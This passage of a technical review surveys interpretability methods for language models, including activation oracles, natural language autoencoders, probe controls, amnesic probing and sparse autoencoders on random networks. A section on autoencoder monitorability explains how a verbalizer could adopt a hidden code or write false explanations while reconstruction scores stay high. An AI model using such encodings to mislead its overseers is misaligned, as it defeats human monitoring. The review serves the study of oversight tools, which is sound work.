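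The most informative test of generalisation used facts that were absent from the oracle's training. The researchers invented 100 people, fine-tuned copies of the target models on their biographies, and ran the copies on prompts such as "My name is Maria Silva". They then asked the oracle for the person's favourite food, country or sport. The oracle had trained only with the original model, and the prompt didn't contain the answer, so a correct answer had to come from the activations or a guess. In the open-weight models, untrained patching was right about 5 per cent of the time and the full oracle about 14 per cent. The oracle reached 35 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku, although the larger training mix did no better there than LatentQA's questions alone.

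The oracle evidently gets some information from the activations, but it misses most of what the fine-tuned models learned, since they answered more than 80 per cent of such questions correctly when asked directly. The oracle may miss so much partly because the models' activations don't hold the facts in a stable form. When Karvonen and colleagues rephrased the questions as yes-or-no questions, the models' own accuracy fell almost to chance.

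Oracles also handled inputs unlike any in their training. When a fine-tuned model and the original were both asked for a joke about a barista, an oracle given only the difference between their activations could point to the subject of the fine-tuning, such as risky financial advice. Oracles were also better than earlier interpretability methods at extracting secrets that models had been trained not to reveal.

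The variety of training tasks seems to matter as well as the amount of data. A mix of 400,000 examples that included text prediction did better on most measures than a mix of the same size with only the two kinds of question, and the full million examples did better still. Training also takes little compute by the standards of the field. The oracle for Qwen3-8B took about ten hours on one H100, a data-centre chip.

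### What changed in 2026

Researchers who tried to use oracles soon reported problems. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that oracles give answers too vague to be wrong, and confidently make up details when users ask for specifics. An oracle may also reconstruct the text near an activation and answer from that text, a shortcut known as text inversion. In one of the paper's tests, an oracle had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem from activations that came before the answer, and it gave the same few numbers whatever the problem.

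Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, blamed part of this on LatentQA's questions. If an activation doesn't contain the answer to a training question, the oracle can reduce its loss only by guessing. They replaced the questions with a new set drawn from the target model's written reasoning. To write each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a piece of reasoning in two and asked about the second part. The question was meant to be hard to answer from the first part's text but plausibly answerable from the first part's activations.

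They measured the effect on AObench, a set of tests they built to be hard to pass by text inversion. On a scale adjusted for guessing, the new questions alone raised the score from 0.244 to 0.310. The complete recipe, which also takes its text-prediction examples from the target model's own output, feeds the oracle five neighbouring layers instead of one, and injects activations at twice the strength, scored 0.435. In one of the tests, the oracle receives activations from identical tokens in different contexts and has to give meaningfully different answers, which it can't do from the tokens alone. The new recipe did considerably better on this test.

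Bauer and colleagues describe the gains in capability as marginal and the gains in ease of use as substantial. Their oracles gave more specific answers with fewer fabrications, but fabrications were still common. Oracles trained on narrow tasks generally matched linear probes and never clearly beat them. So when a researcher can specify a question in advance and label data for it, a full language model may add little except convenience.

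*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight (2026)* extends the inputs further by inserting activations from every layer of the target model into the same layers of the oracle. Its training mix gives as much weight to questions about the user as to predicting text.

### Natural language autoencoders

Researchers can train an oracle only on questions whose answers they know, and they know few answers about what goes on inside a model. They also have to think of the right question to ask it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that the question can prompt a false answer. If a researcher asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle can produce a plausible yes without using the activation. An unprompted mention of Russian is stronger evidence.

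Their alternative, the natural language autoencoder, needs neither questions nor labels. It works like a sparse autoencoder with a paragraph of text in the place of the list of feature strengths. (Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt had proposed a similar design in 2023.) It consists of two language models, both adapted from the target model:

h → verbalizer → text z → reconstructor → ĥ

The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector, with the activation h in place of one token's embedding. It then writes four or five short passages about it. The reconstructor has only the target model's layers up to the one that h came from. It reads the text z, and a learned linear map with an offset turns its activation at the last token into ĥ, an estimate of h. Training minimises the average squared error:

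L = E ‖h − AR(z)‖²

Here AR is the reconstructor, and E stands for the average over activations and over the texts that the verbalizer writes for them. The researchers scale all activations to length one and report the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from h̄ and the squared error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always returned h̄ would score zero.

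The two models need a warm start because the verbalizer initially produces nonsense. The researchers cut passages of ordinary text at random points and saved the target model's activation at the last token. They then had Claude Opus 4.5 list the features of each passage that a language model would use to predict the next words, rather than summarise the passage literally. In effect, Claude had to imagine what the model was "thinking about". The verbalizer learned to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. This typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Claude writes the first explanations without seeing any activations, and its style of short paragraphs with topic headings persists through the rest of training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

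### Rewarding a description for its reconstruction

After the warm start, Claude's descriptions drop out and only the activations matter. The reconstructor's part is ordinary supervised learning, with the verbalizer's texts as inputs and the original activations as targets. The verbalizer can't learn the same way, because it picks each word by random sampling and derivatives don't pass back through that choice. The researchers therefore use reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they earn a high reward. The reward for a text z is

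r(h, z) = −‖h − AR(z)‖²

For the open-weight models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training compares their errors. If one description leads to an error of 0.2 and another to an error of 0.4, training makes the first more likely and the second less likely, regardless of their content. A penalty also discourages large changes from the verbalizer's earlier word choices.

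The autoencoders for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. FVE rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain took more steps than the last. For Gemma-3-27B, this stage took a day and a half on 16 H100s and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. Using an autoencoder also takes a lot of compute, because the verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for every activation. Covering every token of a transcript is impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens. However, one autoencoder can serve several related models. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders (2026)* found that an autoencoder for one model lost little FVE when applied to lightly fine-tuned versions of it.

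If this training teaches a general skill of reading activations, the verbalizer should be a good starting point for an oracle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning verbalizers on LatentQA's questions. This worked better than fine-tuning Claude Opus 4.6 directly, which supports the idea. But first training the model to reproduce the tokens before an activation, which takes much less compute, often worked as well, and more reinforcement learning did not steadily improve the oracles.

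### Why the text need not be true

The loss compares the activation h with its reconstruction ĥ, but never compares the explanation z with anything. Suppose the verbalizer swapped the words "rabbit" and "mouse" in everything it wrote, and the reconstructor swapped them back before reading. The reconstructions and the loss would stay the same, but a person would read a false explanation. The same is true of any code the two models share, including one that looks like gibberish. In early runs without the warm start, some verbalizers began to write garbled text while the fraction of variance explained (FVE) went up.

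A high FVE is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders (2026)* points out that developers validate released autoencoders on the same quantity used to train them. Only the warm start and the penalty on drift keep the text's words close to their ordinary meaning, and neither tests whether the text is true.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a hidden code by altering explanations before the reconstructor received them. Paraphrasing the text, shuffling its points or translating it into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow over training. This is good evidence against a code that depends on particular wording, but no evidence that the explanations are true, because these changes would preserve a factual error such as naming the wrong Korean king.

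The verbalizer can also achieve a low loss without insight by copying the original text. The reconstructor consists of the target model's own early layers, so if the verbalizer could reproduce the text, those layers could recompute much of the activation from it. Explanations do sometimes quote the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rule out complete copying because the explanation is shorter than the passages they train on, but the last few words may be enough to reconstruct most of the activation. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B on only the last 12 tokens of the text and reached an FVE of 0.64. An autoencoder that read the activations at 12 consecutive positions scored about 0.8, and its explanations repeated an average of 11 consecutive tokens from the text.

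Better reconstruction can bring more informative explanations, but it does not always do so. On five tests where Fraser-Taliente and colleagues knew what an activation should contain, scores rose during training for all three Claude models, though sometimes only a little (from 83 to 86 per cent on one test for Claude Opus 4.6). Bazzani and Mossing, who followed training in more detail, found that scores on all their tests rose sharply in the first 100 of 500 rounds of reinforcement learning. After that, the explanations became worse at naming a plausible method behind the model's answer to a maths problem and at revealing when a book was written, even as reconstruction continued to improve. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details useful to a person may give way to details more useful to the reconstructor.

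Bazzani and Mossing also tried rewarding truth directly. For a final 50 rounds, Claude Opus 4.8 scored each explanation for accuracy by comparing it with the original text and the target model's possible continuations. Claims about the text became considerably more accurate. When the researchers instead penalized false claims throughout training, the explanations became vague. Even the successful version leaves the most important claims unchecked, because the judge is instructed neither to reward nor to penalize claims about the model's inner state, for which no one has the correct answers.

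### Changing the rhyme

Because the reconstructor turns text into activations, researchers can edit an explanation and test whether the change affects the target model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," which it normally completes with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, the verbalizer's explanation already mentioned a rabbit several times. This agreed with an earlier finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents its rhyme at that point.

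The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the explanation, "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference:

Δ = AR(z_edited) − AR(z)

They then added this direction to the model's activation at the line break only, with a strength α:

h → h + α ‖h‖ (Δ / ‖Δ‖)

At a steering strength of 0.5 or more, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, in lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The steering worked about half the time, and some of the other completions were barely coherent. Replacing the whole activation with one reconstructed from the edited text had no effect on Claude Opus 4.6. The same replacement reliably produced "mouse" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using an autoencoder trained at the layer where the earlier study had located the planning.

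The experiment shows that the reconstructor has learned directions that affect the target model. It is weaker evidence about the verbalizer. If a researcher wrote the rabbit and mouse texts by hand, the reconstructor would presumably still produce a vector that promotes mice, whether or not the original activation represented a rabbit.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise a related doubt, that a vector made from text about mice may just make the word "mouse" more likely everywhere. So they ran a second test in which the edit did not name the desired output. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and used the edit to steer the model at a single token of the formula. This made odd numbers more common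 than steering with a random vector did, which is better evidence that the text captured something earlier in the computation that affected the answer. But the model's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce the experiment through Anthropic's public interface.

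## Can a probe learn the task by itself?

The suspicion that an explainer supplies part of the answer is older than language-model explainers. Researchers first argued about it over probes, which are simple enough to analyse exactly. A linear probe scores each possible label with a weighted sum of the activation's numbers:

p = softmax(A h + b)

A nonlinear probe is usually a small MLP, which puts a hidden layer between the activation and the scores. Leaving out the offsets, it computes

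p = softmax(W_2 ReLU(W_1 h))

The usual test case is part-of-speech tagging. The probe receives the activation at one word and chooses one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or adverb. Suppose it correctly tags "table" as a noun in "They set the table". The model may have worked this out from the sentence, in which case the probe only reads the result. Or the activation may only identify the word, and the probe has learned from its training labels that "table" is nearly always a noun. Most words have one usual tag, so a probe that works this way can still be highly accurate.

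### Random tags as a control

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well a probe can do by memorising words. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so that "table" might always count as an adverb. A language model has no reason to represent these tags. A probe should therefore get them right only by recognising the word and remembering its tag. Hewitt and Liang call this a control task, and they define

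selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018. These are the results in per cent:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random ones. It has about 1.07 million parameters, while a linear map from ELMo's 1,024 dimensions to 45 tags has 46,000. Evidently, very few of the extra parameters are needed for the real task. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units reduced accuracy by almost nothing and made memorising harder. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes, but it did not reliably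 raise selectivity.

Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe for parts of speech was more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2 per cent) than on its second (96.6), but its selectivity was lower on the first layer (26.0) than on the second (31.4). One explanation is that words are easier to identify from the first layer, so a probe there can rely more on word identity. Hewitt and Liang also put an untrained network on top of ELMo's word embeddings. A probe on its activations scored 96.3 per cent, 0.3 points less than on the trained second layer.

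A probe with low selectivity could have memorised its answers, but it didn't necessarily do so. The large MLP may well have read real grammatical information from ELMo, and its selectivity of 4.5 doesn't mean that only 4.5 points of its accuracy came from ELMo. The most selective probe also isn't always the best choice. In finding which word each word depends on grammatically, an MLP reached 92.3 per cent accuracy and a simpler probe 89.0. The simpler probe may therefore be unable to read some of ELMo's information about sentence structure, although the MLP was even more accurate on the random version of the task.

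### The case for the most accurate probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the choice between "the activation encodes it" and "the probe learned it" as a false dichotomy. They define what a probe should measure as mutual information, the amount by which seeing the activation R reduces uncertainty about the tag T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

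H(T) is the uncertainty before seeing the activation, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can calculate H(T | R) directly, but a probe's average loss on new data, also in bits, estimates it from above. This gives a lower bound:

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − loss of the probe

For English and the language model BERT, H(T) was 3.61 bits and the best probe's loss was 0.23, so the activations carry at least about 3.38 bits about the tag. A weaker probe with a loss of 0.5 would have lowered the bound to 3.11 bits, underestimating the information in the activations. By this measure, researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex it is.

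The rest of the argument uses the data-processing inequality, a theorem that no calculation on a variable can add information about something else. BERT's activations are a calculation on the sentence S, so they can't contain more information about the tags than S does. If no two sentences produce the same activations, a function exists that recovers the sentence from them, so they can't contain less information either:

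I(T; S) = I(T; BERT(S))

Whatever a probe learns to compute from the activations was available in them. Pimentel and colleagues also object that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table. Choosing probes for selectivity therefore favours those that are bad at memorising, even though memorising words is part of knowing a language.

The mathematics is sound, but it makes the measure useless for studying a model. Every layer that keeps the input recoverable scores the same as the raw text, even in an untrained network. In the addition prompt "327+471=", an activation that holds both addends carries complete information about their sum before any part of the model has added them. Pimentel and colleagues accept this, writing that a perfect probe would tell us about language, not about the activations. Their argument does show that asking whether an activation contains some information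 is pointless without a limit on how that information may be extracted. They recommend studying ease of extraction instead, but don't define it.

Real probes also miss some of the information in a model's activations. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. In theory, BERT's activations contain at least as much information about the tags as fastText's vectors, but the estimates favoured BERT in only five of eleven languages because the probes had too little data to extract it all. The practical disagreement with Hewitt and Liang may also be small, since later work found the two groups' controls almost equivalent, according to *Probing Classifiers*.

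### Measuring how hard the rule is to learn

Voita and Titov (2020) quantified ease of extraction in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the correct tags, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the correct tag a probability p, sending that tag takes −log2 p bits, which is 1 bit for p = 0.5 and about 0.015 bits for p = 0.99. But Bob doesn't have Alice's trained probe, so the code also has to include the bits needed to give him one.

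One way to do this never sends the probe at all. Alice sends the first 0.1 per cent of the tags without compression, at log2 45 ≈ 5.5 bits each. She and Bob then train identical probes on those tags, and she uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the tags. With K possible tags and t_1 tags in the first block, the total is

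L = t_1 log2 K − Σ log2 p_i(tags in block i + 1)

where p_i is the probe trained on the first i blocks. If a probe can learn the rule from a few examples, compression starts early and the code is short. If it has to memorise the tags word by word, the code is long even when its final accuracy is high. Voita and Titov used ELMo again, with an MLP that had two hidden layers:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
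|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| First | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| Second | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

Without any learning, the code would take about 5,100 kilobits. At the embedding layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags, but their code was much longer. Voita and Titov tried ten sizes of probe on that layer. The code was shorter for the real tags at all ten sizes, but accuracy was higher for them at only two. A second type of code, which includes the probe's weights directly in the code length and removes unneeded units, gave similar results. With this code, the probe on the first layer kept 55 and 35 units in its two hidden layers for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random ones.

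A short code shows that the relation between activations and labels is simple for the chosen type of probe, but not that the model learned it. On another dataset, Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above the embeddings with random matrices. The code for part-of-speech tags took 462 kilobits from the embeddings, 294 from the random first layer and 192 from the trained one. Mixing neighbouring words with random weights therefore produced about 60 per cent of the trained layer's saving over the embeddings. Researchers have since applied the same check to sparse autoencoders.

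Selectivity and code length can detect a probe that memorises, but not one that does a simple calculation itself, such as the probe that adds 327 and 471. That probe needs only one direction, so it can learn from few examples and its code is short. It is also highly selective, because it would fail if every pair of addends had a random number as its label.

### When control accuracy depends on the model

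The control task assumes that only the probe can learn the random tags. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found evidence against this. Instead of adding a classifier, they gave GPT-2 a sentence followed by the word in question and had it predict a special token for the tag. GPT-2's weights stayed fixed. The only trained part was a prefix of 200 artificial tokens, whose vectors told the model what to do. The table gives accuracy in per cent, both for GPT-2 and for a copy with random weights:

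| Method | GPT-2, real tags | GPT-2, random tags | Random copy, real tags | Random copy, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| MLP probe | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

The two usual checks lead to opposite conclusions about prompting. It has the lowest selectivity of the three methods on GPT-2, which suggests that the prefix learns much of the task itself. But on the random copy, it barely beats always guessing the most common tag, which suggests that the prefix can learn very little without a trained model. All three methods were also far less accurate on random tags when the model was random, so accuracy on random tags depends on the activations as well as the probe. A trained model may simply make words easier to recognise, so that any method can then attach random tags to them.

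Li and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't make prompting parameter-free. The prefix could still learn part of the task. Its failure on the random copy may only mean that a prefix can't steer a network whose layers do nothing useful.

Other methods fit no parameters. *Probing Classifiers* describes work that treats attention weights as scores for pairs of words and passes them to a standard algorithm for building grammatical trees. This avoids the concern that a probe learns the task in training, but the algorithm returns a tree whatever the scores are, so some of the tree's structure comes from the algorithm.

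### Removing what the probe found

Even if we knew exactly what a probe had learned, we still wouldn't know whether the model uses the information. *Probing Classifiers* describes a 2021 study in which Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data where a linguistic property never varied, so the property could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict it from the models' activations.

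Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use by deleting the information. They trained a linear probe for a property and removed the directions it relied on. For a single direction w of length one, the removal is

h′ = h − (w·h) w

which makes w·h′ zero. They then trained a new probe on what was left and repeated the procedure until a linear probe could do hardly better than guessing the most common label. Finally, they passed the altered activations to BERT's output layer and measured how often it still predicted the right word. Before any removal, it was right 94 per cent of the time. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The accuracies below are in per cent:

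| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 264 | 92.34 | 61.92 | 89.65 |
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.00 | 7.05 | 12.31 |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.53 | 83.14 | 92.56 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.12 | 94.21 | 93.75 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.09 | 94.32 | 93.86 |

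A probe could find the start of a phrase with accuracy far above the 59 per cent expected from guessing, but removing this information did not hurt the model's performance. Removing part-of-speech information hurt it much more than removing random directions did. The result for grammatical relations is less informative, because removing them meant removing 738 directions, almost the whole space, and removing as many random directions did nearly as much damage. Across all the properties tested, probe accuracy did not predict how much a property mattered to the model's performance.

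Deletion can also remove features that only correlate with the property. To check this, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct part-of-speech tags back to the model as extra input and retrained its output layer. Word-prediction accuracy recovered to 97 per cent, so the missing tags are enough to explain the damage. The same procedure for grammatical relations raised accuracy to only 74 per cent, which means the deletion had also removed other information.

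The finding about phrases applies only to BERT's last layer, and to inputs in which the model could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word and deleted phrase boundaries from earlier layers, the deletion had some effect around layers 5 to 7. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries in the middle of the network but no longer use them at the end. The method also removes only what a linear probe can read. When the researchers deleted part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers recovered most of it.

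### Learned maps between a network and an algorithm

Some causal methods go further and train a map to find which part of an activation to change. They use causal abstraction, in which a network counts as implementing an algorithm if changing one of the algorithm's variables has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network. Distributed alignment search, from Geiger and colleagues, uses an invertible map φ to convert the activations from two prompts into new coordinates, copies some coordinates from one to the other, and converts the result back with φ⁻¹. The network then continues from the altered activation. Training adjusts φ until the network's output matches what the algorithm would return after the corresponding swap.

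For example, a model should complete "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". One candidate algorithm has a single variable that records whether the second sentence begins with the first or second name. If researchers swap in this variable's value from a prompt whose second sentence begins with the first name, the algorithm's answer changes to "Kristi", and the model's answer should change too. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of new swaps for which the algorithm and the model give the same answer.

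Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if φ can be any invertible function, a perfect map exists between any network and any algorithm that meet five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- No two inputs produce the same activation at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
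- The order of the algorithm's steps fits the order of the network's layers.
- The network solves the task.

These conditions are easy to meet. Sutter and colleagues show that a transformer with random weights almost certainly meets the second one, if rounding is ignored. This is roughly because every activation identifies its input. An unrestricted map can therefore recover the inputs, run the algorithm on them, and return an activation that makes the network give the algorithm's answer.

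The proof doesn't establish whether training could find such a map, so Sutter and colleagues tested this. They compared linear maps with nonlinear ones (reversible neural networks) on the task with names, using Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Nonlinear maps reached 100 per cent accuracy on new swaps in randomly initialised models of every size. These models can't do the task, so they don't meet the fifth condition. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer nonlinear map gave near-perfect accuracy at every stage of training. The accuracy of linear maps rose along with the model's own and came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained.

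Flexible maps can also make findings about where a network stores something disappear. In a small network that compares two pairs of inputs, linear maps worked much worse at the third layer than at the earlier ones, which would suggest that the intermediate results are no longer stored there in the same form. With nonlinear maps there was no such difference. The one exception to the general success of nonlinear maps was an algorithm that copies the first input, which stayed at about 50 per cent. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to a map that was too small.

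A successful swap therefore shows little unless researchers limit the map. Limiting it to linear functions prevents the trick, at least in these experiments, but assumes that the network stores its variables linearly. A more flexible map could reveal variables stored in other ways, but researchers have no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma and compare it to the unresolved dispute over probes. They found that simpler maps became sufficient as the large model trained, which suggests a partial remedy. Measuring a map's complexity, as Voita and Titov did for probes, might distinguish a trained network from a random one when accuracy alone can't.

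### Controls for position and wording

Random word tags help little when a probe can use a different shortcut, so recent studies have built controls for the shortcuts in their own data. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, had a model reason step by step and saved its activation at every token. They then inserted each activation into a run where the model had to answer the same question immediately. Some insertions led to the correct answer, and they trained a linear probe to predict which ones would.

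Insertions from early in the reasoning succeed more often. A probe could therefore do well by estimating an activation's position and ignoring everything else. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained two kinds of control probe to measure this. One had to learn a fixed random label for each position, and the other had to learn the real labels after the researchers had shuffled them among activations at the same position. The scores are averages over 25 tasks and give the chance that a probe ranks a successful insertion above a failed one, so guessing would score 0.5:

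| Labels | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Real, shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |

Position explains only a small part of the probes' success, but the controls don't exclude other shortcuts. For example, if insertions from numerals succeed more often than insertions from commas, a probe could beat both controls by recognising the type of token.

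It is also unclear whether the model uses what the probes read. For each question, Mehrafarin and Konstas calculated a direction from that question's successful and failed activations and turned the model's activation towards it. This raised Llama's accuracy when it answered immediately from 46 to 85 per cent, but finding the directions required knowing the correct answers. Using the average direction for each task instead left accuracy at 46 per cent. A probe that works on new questions has to rely on something the questions share, yet the shared direction did not help. The probe's weights also pointed in a quite different direction from the difference between the average successful and failed activations, with a median cosine similarity of 0.30 for Llama. But a classifier can use some of its weights to cancel noise, so they need not point along the difference it detects.

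Surface features are the main danger when researchers use probes to detect contamination, which occurs when a model's training data included a benchmark's questions. The probe learns to separate suspect questions from questions the model can't have seen. If the two sets differ in topic, length or style, the probe can succeed even if the model memorized none of the questions. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) therefore trained a second probe on features that don't depend on what the studied model computed or memorized, such as character sequences, punctuation, average token embeddings and an unrelated model's predictions. The obvious correction is to subtract the second probe's accuracy from the first's.

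This correction produced false alarms in simulations without any contamination, and their number depended on how many surface features the control probe used. Braun took the largest difference between the two probes at any layer. This measure indicated contamination in 3 per cent of the simulations with 96 features and in 98.8 per cent with 1,200. The larger set was harder to learn from the same number of examples, so the control probe's accuracy fell and the first probe looked better by comparison.

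Braun's revised test measures the change in accuracy from layer to layer, because a constant control then cancels out. It also subtracts the changes that appear when a probe separates two halves of the unseen questions. This second correction was very noisy on real Pythia models. In four audits, its standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the random variation the test was meant to allow for. The study's only significant result had a p-value of 0.0075, which rose to 0.0745 once Braun accounted for the noise. The test also failed to detect contamination in models that other researchers had deliberately trained on benchmark questions, so a negative result is weak evidence that a model is uncontaminated.

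## Do sparse autoencoders and transcoders describe the model or the data?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has no labels to memorise, but it learns from activations, which depend on the text as well as the model. Suppose an SAE has a feature that is active on the word "percent". The feature may exist because the model learned to treat percentages as a group, or because "percent" enters the network as the same vector every time. The SAE could learn that regularity even if the model did nothing with it, and the feature would be equally easy to name in both cases.

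The counterpart of Hewitt and Liang's random tags is to train an SAE on a model with random weights.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

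| Version | Token embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Re-randomised | Random | Random |
| Re-randomised except embeddings | Trained | Random |
| Step 0 | As before training | As before training |
| Noise control | New random vector at every token | Trained |

In the re-randomised versions, each matrix keeps the mean and variance of the trained matrix, to make activations grow through the layers at a realistic rate. The noise control keeps the trained weights but gives a word a different vector each time it appears, so an SAE should find nothing that the words can explain.

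Heap and colleagues scored 100 features from each SAE. For each feature, a language model was given an automatically written description and passages with some tokens marked, and it judged whether the feature was active on the marked tokens. The score is the chance that the model ranks a correct marking above an incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5.

For Pythia-6.9B, the trained and randomised versions had about the same interpretability scores, while the noise control stayed near chance. The SAEs also reconstructed the activations of trained and randomised models about equally well in many settings. The trained version had a clearer lead in the smallest models. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic also found that interpretability scores differed between a trained one-layer transformer and a random one. So the scores sometimes differ between trained and random models, but a high average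 score is not evidence that a model has been trained. Heap and colleagues emphasise that they do not claim SAEs learn nothing more from trained models.

### What survives random weights

A simple model explains how a random network can have interpretable features. Suppose that each piece of text has a few active properties, listed in a sparse vector z, and that the embeddings combine them into a dense vector x = Dz. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

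Wx = (WD) z

If an input x has sparse properties, multiplying it by an untrained matrix W keeps those properties but moves them to new directions. An SAE trained on Wx can recover them, although W has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues found that small random networks with a nonlinear layer could also preserve sparse structure. These networks may also create some sparse structure themselves. Their outputs were almost as easy to describe sparsely when the inputs were plain noise as when the inputs had sparse structure.

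Defenders of SAEs can therefore reply that the features from random transformers are real. A "percent" feature in a random network does respond to "percent", so that description of it is correct. This is a good answer to the charge that SAEs invent structure, but defenders who give it must accept that the structure can come from the text, which is the main problem for someone who wants to know what a model has learned.

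If this explanation is right, the test should also work better on data whose important concepts are not already sparse in the input. A 2024 study of chess models, cited by Heap and colleagues, provides some support. In that study, SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare in the way that a word's meaning is.

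For language, Heap and colleagues looked for a measure of how far a feature goes beyond single words. Let p_t be the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token t in its most active passages. The entropy of these shares is

H = −Σ p_t log2 p_t

A feature active on only one token has an entropy of zero, and one active equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, average entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the randomised models, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. However, the noise control had high entropy throughout. Entropy is therefore informative only together with an interpretability score, because a feature can be active on many tokens for no describable reason without being abstract.

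A second measure looks at what a layer does with the features. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one SAE on the input of an MLP layer and another on its output, and calculated the derivatives

J_ij = ∂(output feature i) / ∂(input feature j)

If most of the derivatives of output features with respect to input features are close to zero, each output feature depends on only a few input features. In Pythia-410M, these derivatives were clearly sparser for the trained model than for a randomised one. The difference was fairly small with ordinary SAEs, and much larger when Farnik and colleagues added a loss term that rewards sparse derivatives. The text alone can't easily explain this result, because both models were given the same text.

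### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised the dictionary. They began with synthetic data for which they knew the right answer. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and built each vector from about 20 of them. The SAEs had the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. These are the shares of true features that they recovered:

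| Type of SAE | All features equally common | Some features much rarer |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

(BatchTopK keeps the strongest features across a batch of inputs instead of a fixed number for each, and Matryoshka SAEs learn several nested dictionaries at once.)

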